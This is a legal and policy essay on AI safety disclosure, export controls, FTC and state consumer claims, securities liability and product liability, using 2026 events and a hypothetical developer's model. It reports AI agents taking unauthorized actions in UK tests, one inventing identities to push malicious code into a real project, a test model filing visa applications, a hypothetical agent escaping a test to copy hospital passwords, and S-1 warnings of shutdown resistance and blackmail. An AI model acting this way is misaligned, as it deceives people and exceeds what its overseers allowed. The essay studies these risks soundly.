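On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. Export controls mostly govern who gets a product, and the government had approved these users.

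Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also committed to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a common industry standard.

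Anthropic can face a legal consequence for breaking the commitments it made in negotiations. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report that in the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the license requirement if the company failed to adhere to them.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, it's hard to see why Anthropic had to withdraw the model until it had new safeguards. CAISI may have said something more qualified, but only Anthropic's summary seems to be public. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Lutnick's own explanation, which was that BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models.

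### What disclosure did for Anthropic

The government had no formal procedure for approving a model in June. It did not object before the launch, but it also made no decision to allow the release. People who defend disclosure argue that a government that has seen the facts should answer for such a decision, so their argument does not apply in this case.

It also matters how specific a disclosure is. Suppose Larkfield tells the authority only that no filter is perfect, and a rival company then shows officials a long conversation in which L-3 gives dangerous help with a virus. The officials have learned something important. If Larkfield had given them the 70% figure, they would already have known that about 300 in every 1,000 such conversations get through. The rival's example would then add little, except perhaps a better idea of how much harm a single failure could do.

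Anthropic had warned that jailbreaks were likely, but it couldn't describe one that nobody had found yet. The government was entitled to react to a new finding. The better criticism is that it didn't explain why this jailbreak was so serious.

Earlier disclosure may still have helped. Officials who had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards could presumably test a new version more easily, and the suspension lasted 18 days. But explanations alone had failed by June 16, and the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic changed the product and accepted new obligations. This supports critics who say a developer must act on a risk as well as report it.

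I wouldn't draw a general rule from this one case, though. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models and had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Also, no similar developer that disclosed less has had a jailbreak reported to the White House, so nobody can say how much worse Anthropic would have fared if it had disclosed less.

OpenAI's experience that month is partly comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, which led officials to ask it to start with a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed its full public launch. It avoided an order like Anthropic's.

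### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for frontier models. According to Mondaq, it would work roughly like this:

1. A developer submits a model, and the government tests its cyber abilities on a classified benchmark.
2. If the model is above a threshold, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model".
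3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days for the government's access. The final order has no criteria for choosing partners, and it states that its review provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. That disclaimer did not apply to Lutnick's action against Anthropic, which he took under export law.

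L-3 might never qualify for this review, because its worst known problem is in virology and the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. Larkfield could offer the model anyway, and CAISI or another agency might gladly test it, but the 31% score wouldn't trigger a designation.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. People outside the process, including a developer's customers, therefore couldn't tell from the announcement what a company had agreed to hand over.

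CAISI checks developers' claims, and other offices decide what to do about the results. The NSA's director makes the designation under the order, and BIS issues export controls. This division has some merit because testers can report what they find without weighing the politics of a ban. But if the deciding office never publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it followed the testers' findings.

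Developers are also under pressure to take part in the review, though it is formally voluntary. At the House hearing that S&P Global covered, Kessler said BIS can restrict a model if its developer doesn't follow the order's process, and that companies now know this. One person familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Larkfield could lawfully skip the review, but it would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

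At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained to Kessler that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies when the rules should be public and apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

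### What UK testers found

AISI's tests show what an outside evaluator can add to a developer's own account. At launch, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the weeks before September, AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs in its cybersecurity tests, and that 17 of them involved Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by using made-up identities to lobby the person who had to approve it.

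The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave well in most of a developer's scenarios and badly in a few demanding hacking tests. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents did nothing unauthorized. But someone who had read only that the level was "low" would probably not have expected an agent to invent people to get its code accepted. A reviewer deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would want to know that this had happened.

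These tests are voluntary for the developer. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, so AISI had no chance to find problems beforehand. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented this, since it doesn't require outside testing.

The NSA may learn a great deal about a model from the order's classified benchmark without the model's users learning anything. A strong but private government review could therefore leave the public card no better than it was.

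### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) lists as internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it.

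Larkfield would have to do more than publish a card to keep such a promise. It would need someone to test its filter and someone else to make sure the company fixed the gap. As written, the accord therefore covers both verification and conduct.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. Trump has called it "morally binding". Its legal effects would have to come from other laws. If Larkfield signed the accord and told customers it had an outside auditor when it didn't, a regulator might treat that as a deceptive practice. If its shares were publicly traded, the false claim might also mislead investors. A court deciding what a reasonable developer would have done could consider what the industry's leaders had promised, even if the defendant never signed the accord.

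### Incident reports and late notice

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the force's leaders warned AI companies against reporting problems late, fixing them inadequately or avoiding responsibility for them. The force's first case involved a model Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications.

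The charter that the force adopted on October 15 gave it until about February 12, 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

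The warning therefore has no obvious legal duty behind it. New York will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, with a penalty for failing to do so. The force's leaders said that delay wouldn't be tolerated, but they gave no deadline or consequence for missing it in that statement. Anthropic's position is somewhat different because it agreed in June to inform the government of any malicious activity, and Commerce could restore the license requirement if it doesn't.

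Late notice is harmful because the people who need the information can't protect themselves until they get it. Suppose an agent running on L-3 escapes a test on March 1 and copies passwords from a hospital's computers. Larkfield's engineers notice the next day, but the company spends 18 days on an excellent investigation before sending the government a complete and accurate report on March 20. A two-line message on March 2 would have done more good than the full report, because by March 20 the hospital has gone nearly three weeks without changing its passwords.

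One weakness of full disclosure is that a careful company may want to understand an incident before describing it, and a hurried report is more likely to contain mistakes. The sensible rule is to require a short notice quickly and a full account later, and not to punish honest errors in the notice.

Developers also need to know which rules already apply to them. According to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael said on November 4 that the task force would publish all the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He said he wanted Americans to be confident that the companies would do the right thing, and warned that "535 legislators" might otherwise write rules that could kill the industry. The list can't create new legal duties, but it could be useful if it showed whether the task force's reporting demand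 has a legal basis.

### What a statutory review would have to specify

Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To create that process, a legislature would have to write rules on several questions that officials answered by improvising in June.

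| Question | What happened in June 2026 | What a statute could say |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Commerce named two models in a letter to one company | Any model above a published threshold, for biological as well as cyber risks |
| What must the developer provide? | Anthropic cooperated voluntarily | Test logs, known failures, and access to the model with and without its filters |
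| How much risk is too much? | Commerce gave no standard in its letter | A severity scale, with a level at which the office may act |
| Who decides? | Commerce, without an interagency review | A named office, which must consider the testers' findings |
| What reasons must the office give? | Commerce gave none in its letter | Written reasons, confidential where publishing them would help attackers |
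| How can the developer respond? | Anthropic negotiated, and a customer sued | A set time to fix the problem, and an appeal to a court |
| What does clearance mean? | The government raised no objection, then acted three days after the launch | Clearance lasts until the facts materially change |

The severity scale is the most technical of these. Anthropic has proposed one for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

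L-3's gap would probably score high on the number of dangerous tasks it opens up, since the filter fails across long conversations generally. It might score lower on ease, because an attacker has to keep the conversation going. If Larkfield published a card saying that long conversations get past its filter, attackers would know where to look, and the gap's score on the last measure would go up. That is a good reason to send some details only to the authority, but not to hide the gap from the public altogether.

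The scale would also have helped in June. Anthropic thought the bypass gave users almost nothing they couldn't get from other models, and the administration thought it exposed dangerous abilities. With an agreed test for the first measure, they could have run the same task on several models and compared the results, as Anthropic says it later did. Both would then have had the same results to work from, even if they still disagreed about how much risk to accept.

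The government's strongest argument is the need for speed. If a jailbreak let anyone attack a power grid, officials couldn't wait weeks for a hearing, and publishing their reasons might spread the technique. A statute could allow an immediate order that expired after, say, 14 days unless the office justified it to a judge in private. Under such a rule, Anthropic might still have lost Fable 5 on June 12, but the government would have had to defend its evaluation by June 26.

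Clearance could reasonably cover the model and the risks described in the file. This would be a compromise between developers, who would like clearance to be permanent, and officials, who would like to be able to change their minds at any time. If the authority read the 70% figure and allowed L-3 to go on sale, it shouldn't order a recall just because a journalist demonstrated one of the failures Larkfield had reported. It should still be able to act if someone found that the filter also fails on single messages in another language, or if Larkfield loosened the filter after the review.

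## Claims that a safety disclosure was misleading

Even if the authority had cleared L-3, its decision would cover only the model. Customers or shareholders could still claim that Larkfield misled them, whether or not the model had ever hurt anyone. Honest disclosure is a strong defense, because people can't easily claim that a company hid a fact it stated plainly. But an opponent can also compare each new safety document with the company's advertising, its internal records and later events.

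### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a company breaks the ban if it says something, or leaves something out, that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be *material*, meaning likely to affect what those consumers choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Its test covers any claim about a product, whereas SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework.

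Suppose Larkfield prints both filter figures in L-3's system card, and a laboratory that bought the model later complains about the gap in long conversations. Larkfield can point to the 70% figure in the card. The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its target audience, and a laboratory's security staff could reasonably be expected to read the card.

Now suppose Larkfield's home page says "L-3 blocks 97% of dangerous requests", with a small link to the same card. The FTC looks at the overall impression. It warned in its 1983 statement that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and said in its 2013 guidance on online advertising that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one. The 70% figure on page 88 of the card probably wouldn't stop the home page from being misleading. It would also show that Larkfield knew the 97% claim was incomplete.

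Materiality is harder to show for catastrophic risks. The FTC generally presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. But a customer who uses L-3 to write marketing emails may not care how it handles virology, since the danger falls mostly on other people. Larkfield could therefore argue that the figure never affected a purchase. That argument is weak if Larkfield advertises L-3's safety, because companies rarely advertise things they expect customers to ignore.

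The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Disclosure is less useful here, because strangers can't protect themselves from L-3 by reading a warning.

### The FTC's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the inquiry concerned allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

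Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC asked for marketing materials and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives. With the safety documents and marketing materials, FTC staff can compare what a company told the public with what its engineers knew. According to CNA, the FTC's authority could reach a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

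The latest public news of the inquiry appears to be from October, when the FTC had not accused either company of deception. If it did bring a case, it might first seek an order rather than a fine, as it generally does for a first deceptive claim. The company would then face civil penalties if it broke the order. Such orders often last 20 years and can require outside assessments, so a company that at first had only a duty to speak accurately could become legally required to change how it works.

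The Justice Department may also become involved. In November it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases, including those against companies engaged in fraud, according to the National Law Review. A criminal fraud case would require proof of intent, which the FTC doesn't need.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one about children's data. Another alleges a public nuisance under state statutes and common law. The other five are common-law claims for negligence, product defects and fraudulent misrepresentation.

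Florida's test for deception is almost the same as the FTC's. The state alleges that OpenAI failed it with statements such as these:

| What OpenAI or Altman said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (company website) | OpenAI put profit and launch dates ahead of safety |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" (LinkedIn) | ChatGPT can lead teenagers to self-harm and addiction, and the free version doesn't check ages |
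| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman) | ChatGPT is unreliable, and OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that it makes mistakes |

The first statement is probably the weakest basis for a claim, because courts often treat general statements about values as *puffery*, vague self-praise that no reasonable person relies on. The LinkedIn post is more specific and is aimed at parents, about a danger they care about. OpenAI could still reply that "helps keep" is not a promise that nothing will go wrong.

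Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI cut the evaluation of GPT-4o to one week to launch it a day before Google released a competing model. Florida says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and it quotes employees who felt the company treated the process as an afterthought. This part of the case comes closest to a dispute over safety documents, because it alleges that OpenAI's testing fell short of what the company had described.

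The complaint quotes the GPT-4 Technical Report, the 2023 document to which OpenAI attached its first GPT-4 system card, but doesn't appear to cite any system card by name. OpenAI warned in the report that the model, given unsafe input, might produce content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida presents the warning as proof that OpenAI has known about the danger since at least 2023. It similarly uses an April 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

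OpenAI could cite the same passages to argue that it didn't hide the danger. But a parent who sees a LinkedIn post about teenagers is unlikely to look up a technical report on an older model. If the post was misleading, the report probably doesn't fix it, for the same reason that page 88 of Larkfield's card doesn't fix the home page.

The old warning could also increase the penalty. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The Tom's Hardware article *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* compares this with New Mexico's case against Meta. The jury in that case found 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would cost $750 million.

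No reported court ruling has addressed these allegations so far. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that the count about children's data depended on federal law. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September, the judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026)). OpenAI does not appear to have filed a public answer to the allegations, and Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him. A spokesperson has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible" for the shooting at Florida State University, one of the crimes in the complaint.

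On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, or failing to warn that it is unsafe. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), Florida doesn't think a footnote about AI making mistakes is enough. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no ruling on it.

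In the motion, Uthmeier quotes the industry's warnings and argues that OpenAI admits providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". That admission is weak evidence of deception, because OpenAI made it in public and nobody seems to think it is false. It better supports the claim that OpenAI was careless to sell the product.

Other states are pursuing OpenAI too. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued the company in October, alleging violations of consumer protection law.

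### What investors can claim

Investors have stronger remedies than most consumers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably.

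Suppose Larkfield sells 100 million shares at $50 each. Investors later learn that Larkfield left out a serious safety incident, and the price falls to $30. Those who bought at $50 and sold at $30 could claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion in total, unless Larkfield proved that something else caused part of the loss. Someone who bought on the market at $70 could also claim at most $20 a share, because the law measures the loss from the offering price.

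These sums are much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 in November, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. In an offering of that size, each dollar of recoverable loss per share would cost about $980 million.

Later buyers may have trouble suing under Section 11 because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that they must trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading. Some Anthropic employees could sell part of their existing holdings from the first day of trading. If those shares didn't come from the registered offering, a buyer on the market might not be able to prove that their own shares did.

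Those buyers could still sue under Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on securities fraud. It covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares, wherever they appear, including in speeches, blog posts and potentially system cards. Investors must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. The rule also applies to private companies, which matters for OpenAI because it doesn't appear to have published a registration statement.

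A chief executive's promise can therefore have legal consequences even if it isn't in the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. If Anthropic later rushed out a model that its staff considered unsafe, an investor might argue that the promise had been insincere. The company would probably reply that it was a general statement about the future. A change of mind alone wouldn't show that Amodei had lied in November.

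### When a safety opinion misleads

Many of the most important statements in a system card are opinions, such as a developer's judgment that a model's remaining risk is low. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when an opinion violates Section 11. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks.

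The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about what it knew, or how it formed the opinion, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer, it may mislead people who assume it has.

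Suppose Larkfield's prospectus says, "We believe the remaining risk from L-3 is low."

- If Larkfield tested long conversations and sincerely reached this conclusion, the opinion doesn't become misleading just because L-3 later helps a criminal.
- If its executives privately thought the risk was high, the sentence is false.
- If they sincerely thought the risk was low but had never tested long conversations, the sentence could mislead investors, who would expect a developer to test its filter thoroughly first.
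- If the company's safety team had told the executives that the risk was high, leaving that out could also be misleading.

Larkfield doesn't have to report every disagreement. The Court gave the example of one junior lawyer with doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

*Omnicare* also gives developers a good reason to disclose more. The Court said a company can avoid this kind of liability by explaining the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is. Anthropic's statement that it holds a weapons judgment "with some uncertainty" is therefore both candid and legally useful. But such a statement protects the company only against claims that the opinion misled investors.

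### Forecasts in a first offering

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many *forward-looking statements*, such as forecasts and plans, from private lawsuits. A company can qualify by attaching meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, an investor has to prove that the company knew the statement was false.

The protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has little public record for investors to check its forecasts against. Its managers know far more than the buyers and have a strong reason to sound optimistic. Courts can still decide, under an older doctrine, that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading.

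A developer has less protection for a forecast such as "we expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" when it goes public than in a later annual report. A statement about the present, such as "our filter stops 97% of dangerous requests", is not protected as a forecast in either case.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies usually describe risks with words such as "could" and "may". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that this wording can mislead investors if the event it describes has already happened.

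*In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned a flaw in Google's social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. After Google discovered the flaw, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described security failures as something that could happen. The court let the investors' claim go ahead, even though Google had already fixed the flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

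The court in *In re Facebook* (2023) held that Facebook's warning about data misuse could mislead investors because the misuse had already happened, even though it hadn't yet seriously damaged the company. Facebook had warned that people could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business, when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

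Both rulings decided only that the investors had alleged enough for their cases to continue. Other courts may be more lenient toward companies. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors don't read a warning about future harm as a description of the present. That reasoning is fair for boilerplate that every company uses, but it is much less convincing when a company warns about a specific kind of event and knows that one has occurred.

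### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a 335-page document in which Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running. SpaceX, which went public in June, listed 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

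Anthropic also told investors that it can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes misuse Anthropic detected in September 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

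Naming these incidents makes it harder to argue that Anthropic presented such risks as merely hypothetical, as do its earlier system cards. For example, it would be hard to claim that the word "could" hid the blackmail results, which were widely reported. Public information doesn't always defeat a securities claim, but it weakens the argument that the company withheld the information from investors.

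A disclosure can list many risks and still give the wrong impression. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". This is a criticism of emphasis, and investors would find it hard to win a lawsuit on that alone. They would have a better case if they could identify a particular fact that Anthropic knew and left out.

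### One sentence before and after an incident

Suppose Larkfield's risk factors include the sentence "Our models could gain access to other organizations' computers without permission." The hospital break-in from the earlier example, in which an L-3 agent copied passwords, then happens on March 1, 2027.

| When Larkfield publishes the sentence | What has happened | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, in its registration statement | No model has done this | The warning is accurate, and the March incident doesn't make it misleading in hindsight |
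| May 12, in a quarterly report | The hospital incident has happened, and Larkfield hasn't disclosed it | The sentence is probably misleading if the incident is material, because "could" suggests that it hasn't happened |

Larkfield could remove the false suggestion from the May version by writing, "In March 2027, an agent running on L-3 copied passwords from a hospital's computers without permission. Similar incidents could happen again." This correction wouldn't settle what Larkfield owes the hospital.

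If the incident had happened on February 1 instead, before the offering, the registration statement itself would be a problem. Larkfield could be liable under Section 11 even if its engineers knew about the break-in but never told the lawyers who wrote the filing, because the company's honesty is no defense under that section. A claim under Rule 10b-5 would be harder to prove, since investors would have to show that someone responsible for the statement knew about the incident or was reckless.

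Larkfield doesn't have to add a sentence to its disclosure after every odd event. If L-3 tried to leave its sandbox and failed, access to another organization's computers would still be hypothetical. A break-in that exposed one harmless test file might not matter to investors. But Larkfield shouldn't judge materiality only by the immediate cost. A small break-in could matter a great deal if it showed the company's controls didn't work or was likely to lead a regulator to suspend the model.

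The sentence could also mislead customers if Larkfield kept it on a sales page for hospitals after March, because a hospital deciding whether to give L-3 access to its network would want to know about the incident. The claim "we have seen no unauthorized access" in an old system card raises a similar problem. It was accurate on the card's date, but Larkfield would be making it again if it cited the card in a sales pitch in April. Larkfield should add a dated correction to the card and stop using the old claim.

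Larkfield might not have to announce the incident immediately. CNA notes that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But that rule mainly concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into somebody else's. Larkfield could perhaps lawfully make no special filing in March, but it would still have to change the sentence before using it again in May. If the investigation was still going on, Larkfield could describe what it knew and say the cause was uncertain.

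## Injury claims after a risk has been disclosed

Accurate disclosure protects Larkfield well against people who say it misled them. But Ana Reyes, the hospital technician who caught a virus that a criminal made with L-3's help, wants compensation because the model was dangerous. She had never heard of L-3 or its system card, so it makes little difference to her that Larkfield published the 70% figure. In an American court she could sue for failure to warn, defective design and negligence, and the card would affect each claim differently.

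State judges made most of this law. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes it in volumes called Restatements. Courts don't have to follow the Restatements, and some states reject parts of them, but they are the closest thing to a common American position. The main Restatement on product liability dates from 1998.

### Warnings that reach the right person

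Under the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them. Disclosure is a better defense to a claim of this kind than to any other. Suppose that in long conversations L-3 often gives bad advice about handling solvents. Larkfield puts a warning on the screen where laboratories set up the model and tells them to start a new conversation every ten messages. If a chemist reads the warning, ignores it and burns her hand, she can hardly argue that Larkfield should have warned her.

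She would have a better claim if the warning appeared only on page 88 of the system card, because few people read a technical report before asking a chatbot a question. The position is less clear when the user reaches the model through another company's product. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot for its patients on top of L-3. Larkfield warned the hospital's engineers, but the patients see only a text box with the hospital's logo. The Restatement has no fixed rule for this. A court would consider how serious the risk is, how likely the hospital is to pass the warning on, and whether Larkfield could practically have warned the patients itself. Larkfield might have required the hospital by contract to display the warning.

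A developer may also have to warn people after the sale. The Restatement requires this if a reasonable seller would do it, which depends on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can find and reach the people in danger. Larkfield has an account for every customer and could message all of them within an hour, so editing the card without telling them would be hard to defend.

None of this helps Reyes much. A warning would not have helped her avoid a stranger's virus, and the criminal would have ignored one. She might argue that Larkfield should have alerted somebody who could act, such as the companies that make DNA to order, but the warning claim is probably her weakest.

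### A warning and a safer design

Reyes would do better to claim that L-3's design was defective. Under the 1998 Restatement, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that L-3 wasn't reasonably safe without it. Her alternative would be the cap of ten messages per conversation.

The 1965 Restatement let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when they did so was not defective. The 1998 volume rejects that approach, saying that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design" because they may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or see little reason to comply. If a company can reasonably design a risk out of its product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place.

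Larkfield's best answers would therefore be about the cap. It could try to prove that legitimate laboratories need long conversations, or that a criminal would start a new conversation and paste in the old text. Both might be good arguments, but their strength would not depend on whether Larkfield had published a card.

California's courts use two tests for a defective design, and a claimant can win under either. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if the claimant shows that it caused the injury and the company can't prove that its benefits outweighed its risks. Disclosure could matter under the first test, because a laboratory that read the 70% figure shouldn't expect the filter to stop nearly everything. But it doesn't change what a bystander expects. The California Supreme Court held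 in 1969 that bystanders can sue over defective products, reasoning that they deserve more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect a product or choose a different one.

### What a published risk proves

The card helps Reyes in a negligence case because she has to show that Larkfield could have foreseen the danger, and she can do so by citing Larkfield's own figure. Without the card, her lawyers might have spent a year looking for an internal email with the same information.

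Larkfield can't claim that it met its duty just by warning people. Under a later Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, a company that gives an adequate warning may still have to take further precautions if it can foresee that some of the risk will remain.

The card also weakens the argument that the criminal, not Larkfield, caused the injury. A crime can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, but it generally doesn't if the risk of that crime is the reason the company should have been careful. Larkfield built its filter to stop criminals. Kierans and colleagues find a similar principle in nuclear power, where plant operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that third parties cause.

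A judge might still hold that Larkfield owed Reyes no duty, because courts are often reluctant to make a company responsible for strangers' crimes. Reyes also has to show that L-3 contributed to her illness. If the criminal could have gotten the same instructions from a textbook or another model, L-3 may not have made the difference. The conversation logs might help settle that question, which the card can't answer.

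A company can know about a risk without being careless about it. Carmakers, for example, know that some of their customers will die on the road. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's liability, and they cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said something similar about nuclear operators. That seems right when the documents show that the company considered a problem and dealt with it, but documents showing that it considered the problem and did nothing would help the claimant.

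### A $1 million fix

American judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent.

Suppose Larkfield releases another model, L-4, with a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests. People try to misuse the model 10,000 times a year, so 100 attempts succeed. Each successful attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $50 million loss. The expected loss is 100 × 1/1,000 × $50 million, or $5 million a year. Larkfield could halve the number of successful attempts by improving the filter, which would cost $1 million a year, including the cost of annoying legitimate customers.

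| | Larkfield does nothing | Larkfield publishes the 99% figure | Larkfield improves the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts a year | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Chance of at least one disaster | About 10% | About 10% | About 5% |

The improvement costs $1 million and prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million, so Larkfield is careless if it doesn't make it. Publishing the 99% figure doesn't change any number in the calculation. The figure also makes the filter sound much safer than it is, since stopping 99% of attempts still leaves about a one in ten chance of disaster every year.

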